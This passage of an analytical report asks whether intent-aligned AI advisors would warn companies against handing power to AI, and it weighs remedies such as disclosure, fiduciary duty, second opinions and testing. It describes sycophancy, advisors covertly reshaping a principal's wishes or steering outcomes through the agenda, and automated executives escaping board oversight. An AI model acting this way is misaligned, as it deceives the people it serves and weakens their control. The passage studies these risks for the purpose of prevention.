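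The definition covers only motives, not knowledge, ability or results. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or fail to realise that H would mind it. It can also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about H would make it more useful but, in Christiano's terms, no more aligned. An advisor that urges the parts company to hand its sales division to an unsuitable system may therefore be fully aligned with the company.

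Christiano also separates two readings of "what H wants", de dicto and de re. Suppose an assistant thinks H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned on the de dicto reading, because it is trying to do whatever H wants, but not on the de re reading, because H doesn't want the particular thing it is trying to do. Christiano intends the de dicto reading. An advisor can therefore recommend the wrong plan and still be aligned, as it might if it thinks the parts company's chair wants the highest profit within three years when she wants a business that can employ people for another generation.

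An aligned advisor would also try to find out what its principal wants. Before asking her, it would weigh how much the decision matters to her, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. Suppose there is, by the advisor's estimate, a 10 per cent chance that it has misread the chair, and a handover based on that misreading would cost £200,000. Asking her would save £20,000 on average, which is worth ten minutes of her time. The same doubt about how she likes her reports laid out would not justify an interruption. An advisor can misjudge when to ask, and Christiano treats that as another honest error.

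Other definitions are stricter. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Under that definition, an advisor that gave bad advice would be misaligned even if it meant well. Christiano accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but he likes it less because it includes problems that he considers less urgent and expects to need different techniques.

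A definition based on motives is hard to apply, because a tester can see an advisor's answers but not what it is trying to do, and can't reliably infer this from its training. Christiano notes that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, a model whose training rewarded thumbs-up ratings is not necessarily trying to earn them. Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and he thinks "what H wants" is even more of a problem.

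### The hopeful argument in premises

The optimists' argument that aligned advisors will warn their principals has four premises:

1. The advisor tries to do what its principal wants.
2. The principal wants to keep power.
3. An advisor that tries to serve such a principal will see threats to that power and report them.
4. The principal will listen and act on the warning.

Intent alignment guarantees only the first premise. A pro-AI bias and misjudged competence both undermine the third, because an advisor that overrates AI may not see what a handover puts at risk. A sycophantic advisor may see the threat but leave it out of the memo. If it does so out of habit, without forming any view of what the chair wants, the first premise fails too.

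A supplier's commercial interest undermines the first premise if the model has learned to put the supplier's income ahead of the client. If the supplier has merely left a convenient error in place, the model may still be trying to serve the client, but the error undermines the third premise. Market selection can also undermine the third premise by favouring advisors that sincerely underrate the dangers of racing. Competition threatens the second premise too, since boards that care more about growth than control may displace boards that don't. The fourth premise can fail despite a clear warning if the directors are so suspicious of a rival that they are afraid to wait.

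A tilt weakens the third premise more than random mistakes would. Suppose the parts company hands over pricing, stock and credit in three steps, and the advisor has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the danger at each step. If its mistakes are independent, it will overlook the danger all three times in less than 1 per cent of cases. But if it overlooks the danger because it overrates AI, it will probably overlook it at every step, and the chance that the board never gets a warning stays close to 20 per cent.

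The third premise could also fail because an advisor is brilliant at most tasks but poor at predicting how a new technology will change institutions. A participant in the LessWrong exchange about gradual disempowerment suggested that commercial pressure may produce systems with such gaps, since this skill is hard to learn from existing data. An AI that matched people at everything would see any problem that people could see, but companies may hand over authority to systems that fall short of that.

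### What a principal can want

Whether an advisor is trying to do what its principal wants depends on what she wants, and she may want several things. Her stated wish is what she asks for. Her considered wish is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. She may also have a wish about how she is advised, including whether she hears objections and who has the last word.

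When the chair writes "draft our plan to delegate", she is asking for a plan, but on reflection she may want the company to still be able to reverse the decision in five years. She may also want the advisor, before drafting anything, to point out that these two wishes conflict.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) notes that researchers have proposed aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. It describes how alignment can fail when the principal works out her goals, when she conveys them to the system, or when the system turns them into actions. An advisor can also affect the first of these steps, because people often ask for advice before they know what they want. A tilted advisor may therefore help form the goals that a tester later uses to judge whether it is aligned.

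A system that follows only one kind of wish can be dangerous. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to make her more productive at work. An assistant that serves only this stated wish might make her stop caring about her friends, family and art, because they take up her attention. In another example, she asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her private reflection, concludes that she would rather break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

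In both examples the assistant steers her without telling her. A wish about how to be advised, such as "tell me what you think and let me decide", would rule out both. Few people give an advisor such instructions in full, so the advisor would have to guess at some of them. Christiano told readers of his post that he meant "wants" in an idealised sense that is hard to define. That sense is closest to the considered wish, but it leaves open how much of the considering the advisor may do for its principal.

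### Five advisors and three kinds of wish

The table asks whether each of five advisors is trying to do what the chair wants, under each kind of wish.

| The advisor | Stated wish | Considered wish | Wish about how to be advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely overrates its own ability | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks what it can |
| Agrees because the chair enjoys agreement | Often | Usually not | Only if she wants encouragement |
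| Puts its supplier's income first | Not when they conflict | No | No |
| Sincerely recommends aggression because the market selected it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns clearly, hears "go ahead" and helps | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |

An advisor that claims a 90 per cent success rate when the true rate is 80 can still be fully trying to serve the chair. This is less clear if it hardly lowers its estimates after repeated failures, like several of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested. Those models may have been unable to learn from the results, or nothing in their training may have made them try. The definition of intent alignment excuses too much if it treats every error that the advisor never looks into as honest. It is reasonable to expect an advisor that is trying to serve the chair to correct an error, if it can, once someone shows it the evidence.

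An advisor that agrees with the chair because she enjoys agreement may have misread what she wants, like the assistant who bought apples, in which case it is aligned but mistaken. Alternatively, training may have given it a habit of agreeing regardless of what she wants. Both advisors might write the same memo, but she can try to tell them apart by writing "I want the objections, including the ones I won't like". An advisor that had misread her should then report the serious problems, while one with the habit might add a few mild objections and still endorse her plan. Sometimes she does want agreement, for example if the board has already voted and she needs confidence for a speech to the staff.

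A capable advisor might also win approval by changing what its principal wants. Kulveit and Hadshar raise this danger about systems that learn how a person's competing wishes turn into decisions. If an advisor made the chair a little fonder of delegation every month, it could agree with her more and more often without saying anything it believed to be false. Her stated wish would eventually match the advice perfectly, so only a comparison with what she would have wanted without its influence could reveal the problem.

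If an advisor favours its supplier's income, whether it is intent-aligned depends on whom it is meant to be aligned with. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, and acknowledge that these may be different parties. Here the supplier creates the model and the parts company uses it. Kulveit and Hadshar compare this kind of arrangement to renting, because one principal tells the system to serve another. But the supplier also wants the company to renew, and a model that put that first could be aligned with the supplier and misaligned with the chair. One defender of the gradual disempowerment thesis doubts that any developer seriously tries to align its models with individual users.

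A model can have the same tilt and still believe its own advice, as the fund advisers did. By Christiano's definition, that model is aligned with the chair, even if she has it only because its errors were profitable. The definition also covers an advisor that serves her because it is rewarded for good service, as an employee is with a wage. Such an advisor might stop being aligned as soon as a different answer brought a greater reward.

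A sincerely aggressive advisor may be mistaken, but it may also be right about what is best for its client. In the earlier example of ten firms competing for one contract, each firm does better with the bold plan, even though the ten together earn less. Korinek and Balwit would call the advisors directly aligned, because their goals fit those of their operators. Social alignment would also require them to consider everyone else they affect. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and does not change course. The system did what he wanted, so it fails only at social alignment. Korinek and Balwit expect such conflicts to need outside rules, since making each system more loyal to its operator would not remove the conflicts.

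Well-meaning advisors could even lead their principals into war. In an online debate about competing AI systems, one participant imagined governments that delegate military decisions to systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. Each system persuades its leaders, in good faith, to commit to rapid retaliation, and the commitments set off a war too fast for people to stop. A critic found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and expected any system with that much power to foresee the risk. But leaders can avoid incompetent systems only if they can recognise them, and models' estimates of their own competence have often been badly wrong.

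Suppose the parts company's advisor tells the board plainly that within three years nobody on the staff will be able to overrule the sales system. The chair replies "go ahead", and the advisor helps. It has done what she asked and given her the kind of advice a reasonable client would want. Refusing could protect her considered wish, but it would take the decision away from her, which would itself be a loss of power.

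*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a blog post, treats obedience and alignment as competing goals for AI developers. An obedient system does whatever its user or institution asks, within limits such as the law. It would help the chair once she had heard the warning. A system that aimed at her deeper values might delay or refuse, and the board would then have an advisor it did not fully control.

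A principal may also approve a risk repeatedly. Suppose the advisor offers to build a successor that will win more customers but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. The advisor discloses this risk, and the chair accepts. If each successor makes the same offer and she always accepts, the chance that all of them are aligned falls to 48 per cent after seven replacements, even if every warning was accurate. An advisor that cared about her considered wish would also tell her where the sequence was likely to lead.

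Researchers disagree about how to classify a similar case. One imagined boards that tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in with them, because the meetings slow their companies down. The executives warn that their decisions will then fit the boards' wishes less well, but the boards insist, although each wishes its rivals would stop. He considered these executives highly, though imperfectly, aligned. Another researcher replied that keeping a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants is a central example of misalignment. He would also call a system misaligned if it took people's property and did not give it back when they asked. By that standard, whether the executives are aligned depends largely on whether a board can still stop them after telling them to go ahead.

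### Incompetence or misalignment

If these tilts count only as incompetence, developers could achieve intent alignment without removing any of them. Alignment would then give much less protection than the hopeful argument requires. If the tilts count as misalignment, an aligned advisor would protect its principal, but "alignment is solved" would be a much stronger claim.

Defenders of the narrow definition can accept that aligned advisors may be incompetent but reply that competence will improve anyway, because clients want good advice and suppliers want to sell it. An advisor that is trying to help may also improve itself. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues more generally that a sufficiently capable system that starts close enough to alignment will converge on it, because it has good intentions and can learn. Such an advisor would want to correct the error if it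 discovered that it was overrating AI.

That helps only if correction outpaces the pressures that cause the tilt. Suppose each new version of an advisor removes half of the previous version's tilt, while training on what customers buy adds 4 points. A tilt of 20 points will fall to 14, then to 11, and eventually settle at 8. The evidence an advisor needs to correct itself may also come late, because it can take years to learn how a handover turned out. The parts company might make its decision with the first version, before any correction.

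Critics of Christiano's definition objected early on that it treats urgent problems as matters of competence rather than alignment, which makes them look less important. Their examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, both of which are part of giving good advice. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research deserves priority. The distinction can still be useful, since a system that is trying to help seems much less likely to cause human extinction than one that is not. But a company can still lose control by following honest but bad advice.

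Someone who counts the tilts as misalignment has to explain how a developer could show that they are gone. The developer would need to compare the advisor with a disinterested baseline on decisions like the parts company's, and no such baseline exists yet. Very rare failures also add up. An advisor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a serious failure in each decision will have about 100 of them in a million decisions.

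A possible reply is that alignment comes in degrees and an advisor only has to be good enough. Suppose 1,000 companies are each considering a handover, and the true values of these handovers are spread evenly from a loss of £50,000 to a gain of £50,000. An advisor that overvalues every handover by £5,000 will lead 50 companies to hand over when they shouldn't, and they will lose £2,500 each on average, or £125,000 in total. If the developer cuts the error to a fifth of that, £1,000, only ten companies will make this mistake, losing £500 each on average, and the total loss will fall to £5,000, a twenty-fifth of what it was.

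On these figures, a developer could accept a small tilt without having to claim it was zero. This reasoning applies only to losses that a company can absorb and later reverse, and a handover that removes the managers may not be one of them.

### Advisors that are both aligned and wise

An optimist in the LessWrong exchange argued that large classes of problems should not arise if people have advisors that are both wise and aligned with them. Adding wisdom makes the argument stronger, because a wise advisor would see the threats that the third premise requires it to see. But developers then have to make advisors wise as well as loyal, and an advisor that consistently overrates AI is not wise about handovers, even if it is loyal.

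A defender of the disempowerment thesis replied that being both aligned and wise was incoherent. He didn't explain why, but Kulveit and Hadshar's argument suggests a reason. People and companies have conflicting wishes and no settled way to combine them. An advisor that chooses between these wishes is partly following its own judgment, while one that doesn't choose may pass the principal's confusion into its advice.

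"Incoherent" is too strong for many ordinary cases. A good lawyer can tell a client that his will is likely to split the family, and then draft it properly if he insists. She uses her own judgment about the consequences and defers to his about what matters. An AI advisor could be loyal and wise in the same way.

However, the defender also asked who exactly would be seeking the advice, and this is a serious difficulty when the principal is a company. Suppose the parts company has three directors, who rank the options as follows:

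| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep the managers | Run a trial | Hand over now |
| B | Run a trial | Hand over now | Keep the managers |
| C | Hand over now | Keep the managers | Run a trial |

If the directors vote on two options at a time, keeping the managers beats a trial, a trial beats handing over the division, and handing it over beats keeping the managers, each by two votes to one. So the board as a whole has no favourite option, and the order of the votes decides the result. If the directors first choose between the managers and a trial, and then compare the winner with a handover, they will hand over the division. If they start with the trial and the handover, they will keep the managers.

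An advisor that drafts the board's agenda can therefore determine the outcome while obeying every vote, even if it has only a slight preference for AI.

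## Remedies, from disclosure to independent advisors

A board can protect itself against a biased advisor without deciding whether the advisor counts as aligned. It can find out who profits from the advice, change how it pays for advice, consult someone else, or test the advisor on cases like the board's own. Each safeguard counters only some of the pressures towards delegation and racing.

### Disclosing who profits

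The cheapest safeguard is to make suppliers reveal what they stand to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this protects clients. Students acting as clients estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Clients always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high, and only some clients learned of this conflict. Cain's dissertation of the same name, which gives the experiment's results, reports that the jars held $18.16 on average.

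| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate by clients | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of clients' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Clients' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4. The gap between the advice and the clients' estimates grew by only about $2.50, a change that could be due to chance. The clients' average estimate ended up almost exactly right, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice offset this. But individual estimates were further off, and clients earned less, though the fall in earnings was not quite statistically significant.

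Because this undervaluing made the result harder to interpret, the researchers ran a second experiment with 261 people, using local house prices, which people judged more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $255,000. Clients discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but they had more exaggeration to correct.

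Disclosure can make advice worse. According to Cain, advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they hear, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have warned the client. Clients also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference.

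An AI model may feel no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but training could still teach it to exaggerate when it expects scepticism. A tester could check for this by giving an advisor the same files twice and telling it, in only one of the runs, that the board will read a statement of the supplier's interests.

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisers help clients guess how many dots in a large grid were filled. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between a reward for accuracy and a larger possible reward for misleading the client. The conflicted reward was chosen by 63 per cent of advisers when their choice would stay secret and 33 per cent when they had to disclose it. Disclosure also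 cut the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of clients who guessed correctly from 14 to 35 per cent.

An AI supplier can likewise refuse a commission for recommending a particular sales system, and a disclosure rule might lead it to do so. But a supplier that makes its money from AI can't as easily give up its interest in more delegation to AI. That conflict of interest resembles the one in the experiment where disclosure backfired.

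The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. In Sah (2019), *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, disclosure tended to make untrained people more biased when they played financial advisers and less biased when they played medical ones. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias, apparently by reminding them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) are less hopeful in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas much real bias is unintentional.

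Clients may also follow advice they distrust. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that clients who learn of an adviser's interest can feel obliged to satisfy it. The parts company's chair is unlikely to worry about disappointing a chat model, but she might feel awkward about rejecting its advice in front of the supplier's account manager. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) recommends involving an outside party in disclosures and encouraging clients to take time to think.

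Suppliers can disclose only what they know. A supplier knows that it earns a penny for each price its system reviews, but it may not know that its model overrates new AI systems. It may never have tested for this, and staff who share the model's optimism may see no reason to. Even from an accurate statement about income, the chair can't tell how large any error is. A test result, such as "this model endorses handovers 15 points more often than a panel of experts", would be more useful to her because she could correct for the difference.

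### Changing how advisors earn money

Britain and the Netherlands went further than disclosure and banned commissions on many financial products. Most of the British rules took effect at the end of 2012, according to the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2020). Investment Executive, a trade publication, reports later FCA figures showing that about 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice by 2020, up from 3.1 million in 2017, and that the share satisfied with it had risen from 48 to 56 per cent. The number of advisers rose from 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*.

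These figures count against a collapse in advice, but they don't show that the ban improved it. The client figures start five years after the ban, and some advisers may have left before it took effect. Britain also raised the qualifications advisers needed in the same reform, so any improvement could have come from better training.

Access to advice remained a problem. King reports in *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'* that the regulator found firms offering similar services at similar prices, which affected how many people sought advice. In *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets*, the think tank cep concludes that advice seems to have become harder to get in both countries, especially for people with less money. In *Improving consumer engagement with financial services*, Oxera describes the same concern about an "advice gap" but warns against treating either country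 as simple proof for or against a ban.

The Dutch ban on commission began on 1 January 2013, according to CMS's *Extension of the prohibition on commission* (2013). The Dutch regulator, AFM, soon noticed that firms were charging more varied prices. The rules also cover firms that sell their own products. According to AFM's guidance, these firms must calculate what their advice and distribution cost, which makes it harder for them to present advice as free and recover the cost through the product. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that a later check of 53 advisers and intermediaries, nine product providers and four service firms found general compliance. The check did not examine whether clients were better off.

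BVI's *Effects of inducement bans* (2023) compares household investments in 13 western European countries and finds that the British and Dutch bans had no effect on returns but discouraged people from investing in funds. BVI represents the German fund industry, which has a stake in keeping commissions. The study's measure also includes bank deposits and pensions, which could hide an improvement in the investments that advisers influence. But the bans could also have had no effect on returns because many advisers sincerely believed in what they sold, as those in Canada did.

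The success of a ban on commission may also depend on how alert customers are to the incentives behind the advice. Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank paper trials ban on commission* describes a theoretical model in which financial firms can advise customers directly or through intermediaries, and this alertness is crucial to a ban's effect.

A British pensions rule is the closest parallel to the parts company's decision. In June 2020 the regulator banned advisers from charging a fee only if the client gave up a defined-benefit pension for one without that benefit, as the FCA's *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* (2025) explains. The regulator had found that many advisers gave poor advice and that these fees encouraged unsuitable transfers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Evaluation Paper 25/1 on contingent charging and other remedies* (2025). An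 AI supplier that charges little for advice and profits from the sales system that follows has a similar reason to recommend the handover.

The equivalent rule for AI would require that the supplier earn the same from its advice whether the board hands over the division or keeps its managers. If the supplier also sells sales systems, it could not sell one for that division. Over several versions of the model, the rule would also remove one reason for a supplier to keep a model that overrates AI, but it would not change how the model already in use rates AI.

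It could also create an advice gap between companies. Suppose an independent review of a proposed handover costs £5,000 and lowers the chance of a mistake by 5 percentage points. For the parts company, with £200,000 at stake, the review is worth £10,000. For a small shop with £20,000 at stake, it is worth £1,000, so the shop will probably rely on whatever advice its software supplier includes for free.

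### A legal duty to put the client first

A fiduciary is a trusted agent with a legal duty of loyalty and care to a principal. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a procedure for building and auditing AI systems that meet this duty. The designer works out the context in which people will use the system, identifies its principals and assesses their best interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires.

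*AI loyalty* (Aguirre et al., 2020) is an earlier, related proposal. It calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts users' interests first. It suggests criteria for judging loyalty and discusses ways to encourage it, from market pressure to strong regulation. According to the paper, many AI systems subtly benefit their makers or funders at users' expense, and no rule in 2020 required AI systems to serve users' best interests as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers must. Newer laws on AI safety or transparency do not necessarily create a duty of loyalty, so a company that buys AI advice today should still check its contract.

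A duty of loyalty should stop a supplier from knowingly leaving its model overconfident to sell more agents. A supplier that never checked for overconfidence may have been careless without being disloyal. A duty of care could require it to test the model before selling it as an advisor on delegating to AI, so that ignorance of a bias would no longer be an excuse.

The duty would be hard to enforce, because a court would need evidence of a pattern of poor recommendations, and the harm may take years to appear. The duty would also do little about racing. If ten firms compete for a contract that only one can win, a loyal advisor may have to tell each of them to take the bold plan. Directors who want to protect people outside the company would need to say so in their instructions, or governments would need to set limits for all ten firms.

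### Second opinions and assigned opponents

Another safeguard is to get a second opinion. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) tested this in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, using a similar dot-counting task. The first adviser knew the right number but profited if the client guessed too high. Some clients also heard from a second adviser, who profited from accuracy but had to estimate the number from the grid. Of the first advisers who knew about the second opinion, 78.7 per cent gave advice too high for the client to win a reward, compared with 50.5 per cent of those who didn't know or had no second adviser to consider. Even so, 48.0 per cent of clients with two advisers guessed correctly, compared with 29.2 per cent of those with only a conflicted adviser.

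First advisers also became more biased when a second opinion was available for $2. Many seem to have taken this as permission to look after their own interests. They exaggerated less when they knew the second opinion would come from an expert and be easy to get, probably because it could expose them.

AI makes it easier to avoid this problem. The parts company can ask for a second opinion without telling the first advisor, which would be difficult with a family doctor. It can also withhold the chair's preference and the first memo from the second advisor, so that neither influences the second opinion.

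A board can instead assign someone to argue against the handover. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research in political science and psychology, concludes that such devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity, despite serious practical difficulties. One difficulty is that everyone knows the devil's advocate is playing a part and can ignore the objections. An AI advisor can write the opposing case in minutes, but if it favours AI, it may write a weaker one. To check, the board could ask people to rate the quality of the memos for and against the handover, without telling them which side the advisor recommended.

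George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed a more demanding system for presidents, in which advisers who really disagree argue for different options and the president manages the debate. Managing it means making sure that every serious option has an advocate, compensating for differences in the advocates' resources, and correcting faults in the process before they affect the decision. George allows some advocates to come from outside the organisation.

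At the parts company, four options would each need an advocate: the handover, keeping the present managers, a one-year trial and an outside sales firm. The advocates could have very unequal resources. If the head of operations has only an afternoon to answer a 40-page memo from an AI system, the board will hear a thorough case against a hurried one. The chair could give her a week, an analyst and her own AI assistant. The advocates might also all use the same forecast of the rival's sales, which would be a flaw in the process.

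Someone other than the AI advisor should also set the agenda, since the order of votes can decide the result when directors rank the options differently. That person needs enough authority to make the chair wait. Even a well-run debate can't correct a bias that all the advocates share, as Kertzer and colleagues' experiments on groups suggest. Debate also takes time, so a director who believes the rival will not wait may argue that holding one is dangerous.

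### What makes an AI advisor independent

A second AI advisor can depend on the first, or on the seller of the proposed system, in ways the board doesn't see. Four criteria would help the board decide whether to treat it as independent:

- **Ownership.** Neither the first advisor's supplier nor the seller of the sales system owns or controls its supplier.
- **Income.** Its supplier earns the same whichever option the board chooses.
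- **Training data.** Its developer did not train it on the first advisor's answers or on ratings by the same AI judges.
- **Model family.** It is not a version of the same underlying model, including one sold under another brand.

A human consultancy would fail the last criterion in practice if its staff used the first advisor's model to write their report.

Models that meet all four criteria can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, against a third by chance. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

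Choosing a different supplier made only a modest difference. After controlling for the models' accuracy and some other features, having the same developer raised the rate by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A board that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two advisors that are unusually alike in their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

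These studies mostly concern questions with right answers, not advice about delegation. The salary experiments give a more direct reason to expect models to share a bias toward AI, since all 11 models overestimated pay for AI jobs by more than they did for matched non-AI jobs.

Suppose that 100 proposed handovers are all unsuitable and each advisor wrongly endorses 20 of them. If two advisors err independently, both will endorse about 4, so the second will catch about 16 of the first one's 20 mistakes. Now suppose that a shared tilt towards AI leads both advisors to endorse the same 10 proposals, and that each advisor's other 10 mistakes are random. Both will then endorse about 11, and the second will catch only about 9. If a third advisor had the same tilt, all three would still endorse about 10, compared with fewer than one if their mistakes were independent.

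A second model that grades the first one's work has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Boards can check ownership and income in contracts, but suppliers often keep their training data and the origins of their models secret. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Boards would be safer measuring independence directly, by giving both advisors past cases that experts have judged and counting the mistakes they share.

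The parts company's sales managers may be a better check than another model. They didn't learn about pricing from the same training text, and they know the customers. They also have an interest in keeping their jobs, but everyone on the board knows which way that would bias their advice. An outside specialist who will work for neither the managers nor an AI supplier could check the managers' figures.

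### Testing and training advisors

Routine tests would give boards better evidence than suppliers' assurances. A tester would reverse the chair's stated leaning, replace the AI option with a matched non-AI one, change who profits, and compare the advice with expert judgments or recorded outcomes. To measure how much the chair's leaning changes the advice, to within 5 percentage points, the tester would need at most about 770 different files for each leaning. That is a lot of work for one board but manageable for an industry body or regulator that tests advisors for everyone.

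Published test results would let boards choose advisors without relying on an advisor's confidence or a few successful clients. Suppliers could also train their models to do well on the tests. A model could learn to recognise the test files and still favour AI in real cases, so the tester should keep some files secret and replace them regularly.

In August 2025, Georgetown Law published a list of questions about how AI companies handle sycophancy. The questions include whether a company will publish its sycophancy tests before releases and which independent groups can examine its systems. Others ask whether the company compared more and less sycophantic versions to see which kept more paying users, and whether the pay of executives responsible for safety depends on user growth or the number of daily messages. Outsiders could use the answers to judge whether a supplier had noticed a conflict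 between good advice and revenue, and what it had done about it.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI voluntarily promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a release. This could prevent another obviously flattering update. It would be less useful against a slight tilt towards delegation, which testers chatting with the model might regard as good business sense.

Developers can also train against sycophancy. They could give a model pairs of files that differ only in the chair's leaning and reward it for making the same recommendation in both. The training should also include files in which the chair's note contains real evidence, and reward the model for changing its advice in response, so that it doesn't learn to ignore useful information. This method would not remove any tilt that is independent of the chair's leaning.

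A simpler rule is that no advisor should judge its own appointment. The parts company's advisor could describe what it can do and supply its records, but somebody else would recommend whether to put it in charge. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, and the board no longer depends on forecasts that have often been far too optimistic. Another AI model may not be the right judge, since GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro overrated each other's work as well as their own. A trial in which managers keep the final say would give the board actual results. The rule should cover successors, other products from the same supplier, and small extensions of authority, because a system that already sets prices could otherwise recommend that it also take over stock.

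If the board goes ahead, it can limit its reliance by having managers set some prices without seeing the advice, which resembles the cap in Oberman's model. This also preserves the skills the company would need to reverse the handover.

For the market to select better advisors, buyers need evidence about clients as well as models. Suppliers could report how all the companies that followed their advice fared, including those that closed, though companies may refuse to share their results. Better records also can't help when bold advice is right for each of several rival companies but harmful to them as a group. The rivals would then need an enforceable agreement, or a government would need to impose one.

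The table shows whether each remedy helps with each of the five pressures. "Partly" means that a remedy helps only under some of the conditions described above. Many entries are inferences from research on human advisors, not results from trials with AI advisors.

| Remedy | Agreement with the client | Pro-AI bias | Misjudged competence | Commercial interest | Market selection for aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
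| Disclosing the supplier's interests | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Making income independent of the advice | No | Partly, over several versions | No | Yes | Partly |
| Fiduciary duty | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if enforceable | No |
| Independent second opinion | Yes, if it doesn't know the client's view | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Assigned opponent or multiple advocacy | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
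| Routine tests with published results | Yes | Yes, with matched options | Yes, with recorded outcomes | Partly | Partly |
| Training against sycophancy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Barring advisors from judging their own appointment | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reporting all clients' results | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
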